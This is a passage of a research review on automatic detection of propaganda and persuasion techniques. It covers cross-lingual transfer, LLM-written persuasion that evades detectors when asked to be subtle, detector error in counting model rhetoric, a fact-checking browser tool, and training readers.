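Training on English made the model much worse at naming propaganda techniques in Arabic than it had been with no training. But the model trained on Arabic named techniques in English as well as the model trained on English did.

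One likely reason for the asymmetry is that techniques are more than twice as common in the Arabic texts as in the English ones. A model trained on English would learn to predict no technique most of the time, and so would miss most of the techniques in Arabic. A model trained on Arabic would predict techniques too often in English, which fits its lower yes-or-no score there (60.7, against 68.3 before training). If so, part of the loss comes from a badly placed threshold, and a few hundred labelled texts in the new language might be enough to correct it. KInITVeraAI used separate thresholds for unfamiliar languages in 2023 for the same purpose.

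The last row also gives a baseline for the good Arabic scores. A program that answers "loaded language" every time scores 46.6, only 11 points below the best version in the table. The version trained on both languages scored zero on 11 of the 14 techniques with fewer than 20 examples in the Arabic test set.

### A new job or a new set of articles

A model trained for one task may do poorly on another, even on the same texts. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained the model only to mark propaganda spans in Arabic, it scored 48.5 on the yes-or-no question of whether a text contained propaganda, compared with 75.4 for a version trained on that question. This is odd, because marking a propaganda phrase implies a "yes". The model had probably learned to list phrases without connecting them to a question in a different format. Counting any marked phrase as a "yes" would be a fairer test of what it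 had learned. Training on all the tasks together avoided the problem.

Changing the articles can affect a detector's performance as much as changing its task. Kmainasi and colleagues added 97 news articles to a collection of 250 English ones and trained yes-or-no detectors on the original and enlarged collections.

| Training data | New English test | Old English test |
|---|---|---|
| Old articles, yes or no only | 58.2 | 64.1 |
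| Enlarged set, yes or no only | 71.1 | 59.3 |
| Enlarged set and Arabic, all jobs | 73.5 | 68.5 |

Training on the enlarged set raised the detector's score by 13 points on the new test but lowered it by five on the old one. A team that looked only at the new test would have reported a large improvement. Training on more tasks and a second language raised both scores, which is better evidence that a system has learned something general.

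### Persuasion written by language models

Competition test sets contain texts by people who weren't trying to avoid a detector. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) examined a harder case, persuasive texts produced by language models. They took persuasive texts from the SemEval-2023 news data, the DIPROMATS tweets and a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini then produced new versions, about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same four models also served as detectors, classifying texts as persuasive or not without seeing labelled examples. The table gives the average change in F1 in English from the human originals.

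| Instruction to the writing model | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Write a persuasive text from a one-sentence summary | +9.75% |
| Rewrite to persuade more strongly | +5.33% |
| Paraphrase at the same level of persuasion | −0.67% |
| Rewrite so that the persuasion is subtler and harder to detect | −20.42% |

By default, the models overdo persuasion and make it easier to spot, so machine-written persuasion isn't inherently hard to detect. But anyone who wants to avoid detection can ask for subtlety. Suppose a detector starts with precision and recall of 0.80. If the number of false alarms stays the same, a 20% fall in F1 means that it finds about 56% of the persuasive texts instead of 80%. Modzelewski and colleagues found the same pattern in the other five languages.

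Two people checked 400 of the English texts, and both judged about 98% of them to meet the criteria on persuasion. This mostly answers the objection that the subtler rewrites were no longer persuasive and the detectors were right to pass them. However, the checkers also had to judge whether each text followed its instruction, so they presumably knew that it was meant to persuade. The experiment also covers only prompted models answering a yes-or-no question, and fine-tuned technique detectors might do better or worse on subtle rewrites.

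### Measuring a model's rhetoric with a detector

Jose and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write propaganda articles and neutral ones on the same subjects. They then counted the propaganda techniques in each with six detectors trained on the PTC, one per technique. By this count, GPT-4o used flag-waving three times as often as human propagandists and appeals to fear four times as often.

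A detector's count of a propaganda technique includes both the real instances it catches and its false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the sentences with flag-waving and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a 100-sentence human article with 4 real instances, it reports about 8 (3.2 real and 4.8 false). In a machine-written article of the same length with 12, it reports about 14, so a threefold difference appears as less than twofold. Errors can also create a difference where none exists. If both articles have 4 real instances, but the detector wrongly flags 15% of the other sentences in the machine-written one, it reports about 18 there and 8 in the human one.

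The second kind of error is more worrying here because the classifiers were trained on human journalism from 2017 to 2019. Jose and colleagues found that the flag-waving classifier reacts to phrases such as "our state" whatever the context, and that it flagged a sentence about praying for the state after an earthquake. If GPT-4o writes "our" more often than journalists do, some of the extra flag-waving detected in its text isn't real. The name-calling classifier flagged a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", and the appeal-to-fear classifier flagged ordinary earthquake reporting.

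To check the classifiers, three annotators marked propaganda techniques in 200 of Llama's articles. The table compares the classifiers' F1 on the PTC with the agreement between their counts and the annotators' counts, measured by kappa, and with the agreement among the annotators' own counts.

| Technique | F1 on the PTC | Detector and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | 92 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.62–0.72 |
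| Name calling | 84 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Loaded language | 80 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Appeal to fear | 79 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 78 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.56 |
| Doubt | 76 | 0.03–0.37 | 0.30–0.46 |

F1 and kappa measure different things, but comparing how the techniques rank on each is still informative. Flag-waving had the best score on the PTC but only middling agreement on machine-written text, while loaded language did well on both. Jose and colleagues dropped doubt from the analysis because agreement on it was so low. They also counted a detection only when the classifier's probability was at least 90%, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The human annotators checked only Llama's articles, so the striking figures for GPT-4o rest on the assumption that the classifiers make similar errors on its writing.

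When the models were told to write neutral articles, a separate classifier that judged whole articles flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's as propaganda. Jose and colleagues treat these flags as the classifier's mistakes, but some may be correct, since a model can fail to follow the instruction to be neutral.

Large differences are still credible despite these problems. After Jose and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to avoid propaganda, the average number of techniques detected per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8 with the most effective method, and two people who checked 50 of the new articles found at most one that was propaganda. Detector errors could hardly explain so large a change. Twofold or threefold differences between writers are much less reliable.

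### What users of a verification tool see

Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a technique detector that journalists and fact-checkers can already use. It is part of an assistant in a browser extension with more than 140,000 users, although the assistant received only 18,106 requests in 2025, about 50 a day. A user submits the address of an article, and the assistant highlights the sentences in which it detects any of the 23 techniques from SemEval-2023. Hovering over a sentence shows the names of its techniques, and a list at the side shows all those found in the article. A slider sets how confident the classifier must be before a sentence is highlighted.

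The classifier has an average micro-F1 of 41.8 and a macro-F1 of 23.7 over nine languages. Milner and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, but if the two are about equal, each is about 42%. For an article in which annotators would have assigned 30 labels, the tool would then show about 30, of which 12 or 13 would be right and 17 or 18 wrong, and it would miss 17 or 18 real ones. A wrong label can still be useful, because it may mark a passage that uses a different technique. Moving the slider up would normally remove more wrong labels than right ones, but the user would also see fewer of the real techniques.

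The lower macro-F1 means that some technique labels are much more reliable than others. A label of "loaded language" is probably right fairly often, but one of "straw man" probably isn't. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) used a classifier from the same research to analyse disinformation and left out the seven techniques that were rarest in the training data. A tool for the public could do the same, or at least show how reliable each label is.

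Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, who rated the assistant 3.56 out of 5 overall. They also watched journalists use it and, at users' request, added pop-ups that explain each classifier. The assistant also searches for earlier fact-checks and checks the reputation of websites, so its overall rating is weak evidence that the technique labels are useful.

### Techniques in honest advocacy

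Honest advocates use the same techniques as propagandists. In their 2020 list of examples of the 14 techniques, Da San Martino and colleagues illustrated repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" and name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization called the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". Both fit the definitions, and few people would want software to warn them against either. A technique is evidence of an attempt to influence people, but sermons, election speeches and public health campaigns also try to do that.

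Detecting a technique is also less useful for picking out propaganda if ordinary texts often use it. Kmainasi and colleagues count any text with a technique as propaganda. By that rule, 64% of their Arabic texts are propaganda, although many of the texts come from the articles of 300 news agencies on subjects including science and technology.

The 2020 organisers ended their overview by warning that a deployed system may detect propaganda where there is none. They wanted such systems to teach people to spot propaganda for themselves, so that they would eventually not need the software, and to make clear that "not everything that appears to be propaganda actually is". Kmainasi and colleagues add that somebody could use a detector to suppress satire or legitimate criticism, and they recommend it only as support for trained reviewers. Given the browser tool's accuracy, that restriction seems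 like the least anyone should require, because a platform that removed posts based on such labels would punish people for writing forcefully.

### Help with detecting disinformation

Technique labels could still be useful as evidence for another task. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) tried this with disinformation in *PCoT*. They give a language model definitions of the SemEval-2023 techniques and prompt it to identify which of the six broad categories appear in a text, with reasons. They then give it the text again with this analysis and prompt it to classify the text as disinformation or not.

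This approach did 15% better on average than competing methods across five language models and five datasets. Two of the datasets contain only articles from 2024 onwards, which the models could not have seen in training. Labels can evidently help with a second task even when they are not very accurate. In the first step, the models' average micro-F1 for the six categories was 72.2 on English articles from the 2023 competition, compared with 66.4 when the prompt gave only the names of the categories.

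Some of the gain may come from having the model analyze the text before it answers, rather than from persuasion knowledge. Style may also be unusually informative in these datasets. One of the two new datasets comes from an EU database that pairs pro-Kremlin articles with the credible sources that debunk them. If the credible articles in the test are mostly those sources, the model may be using rhetoric to separate partisan commentary from fact-checking prose, which is easier than separating false reports from true ones.

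Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, separated some of these influences. They taught language models 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation, then asked them to rate how believable various claims were, from 1 to 7. They measured the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was 0.77 with no briefing and 1.61 with the strategies. A short reminder that persuasion doesn't make a claim false raised the gap to 1.00 on its own and to 2.06 with the strategies. Learning the strategies therefore helped even without the reminder, at least for this model.

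Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted differently. On false claims about which it had no factual knowledge, its gap was 0.88 without a briefing. Briefing it on the strategies cut the gap to 0.44, because the model became more suspicious of true claims but not of false ones. The 2020 organisers had warned about this mistake. Adding the one-sentence reminder apparently prevented it, and the gap rose to 1.96.

GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The experiments with rewritten texts found that language models tend to make persuasion obvious when they write freely, so these false claims may have been easier to recognise by their rhetoric than false claims written by people.

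### Teaching readers

Guo and colleagues also gave their briefings to 749 American adults in an experiment with a preregistered main measure. Participants who learned the strategies read how common each one is and practised on three claims with feedback. All participants then rated 20 claims.

The strategies and the reminder together widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excludes zero (0.03 to 0.80), and 0.04 on familiar ones. This makes sense, since people who already know about a topic have less need to judge a claim by its wording. The training did not make people cynical, since average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group (5.08 to 5.09).

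This modestly supports the organisers' hope that learning about techniques can help people judge what they read. But the participants studied accurate descriptions of the strategies and then worked without software. People using a tool whose labels are wrong more often than right might misunderstand the techniques or learn to ignore the highlighting. Testing this would require a similar experiment in which one group sees the detector's labels, a second sees human annotators' labels and a third sees none.
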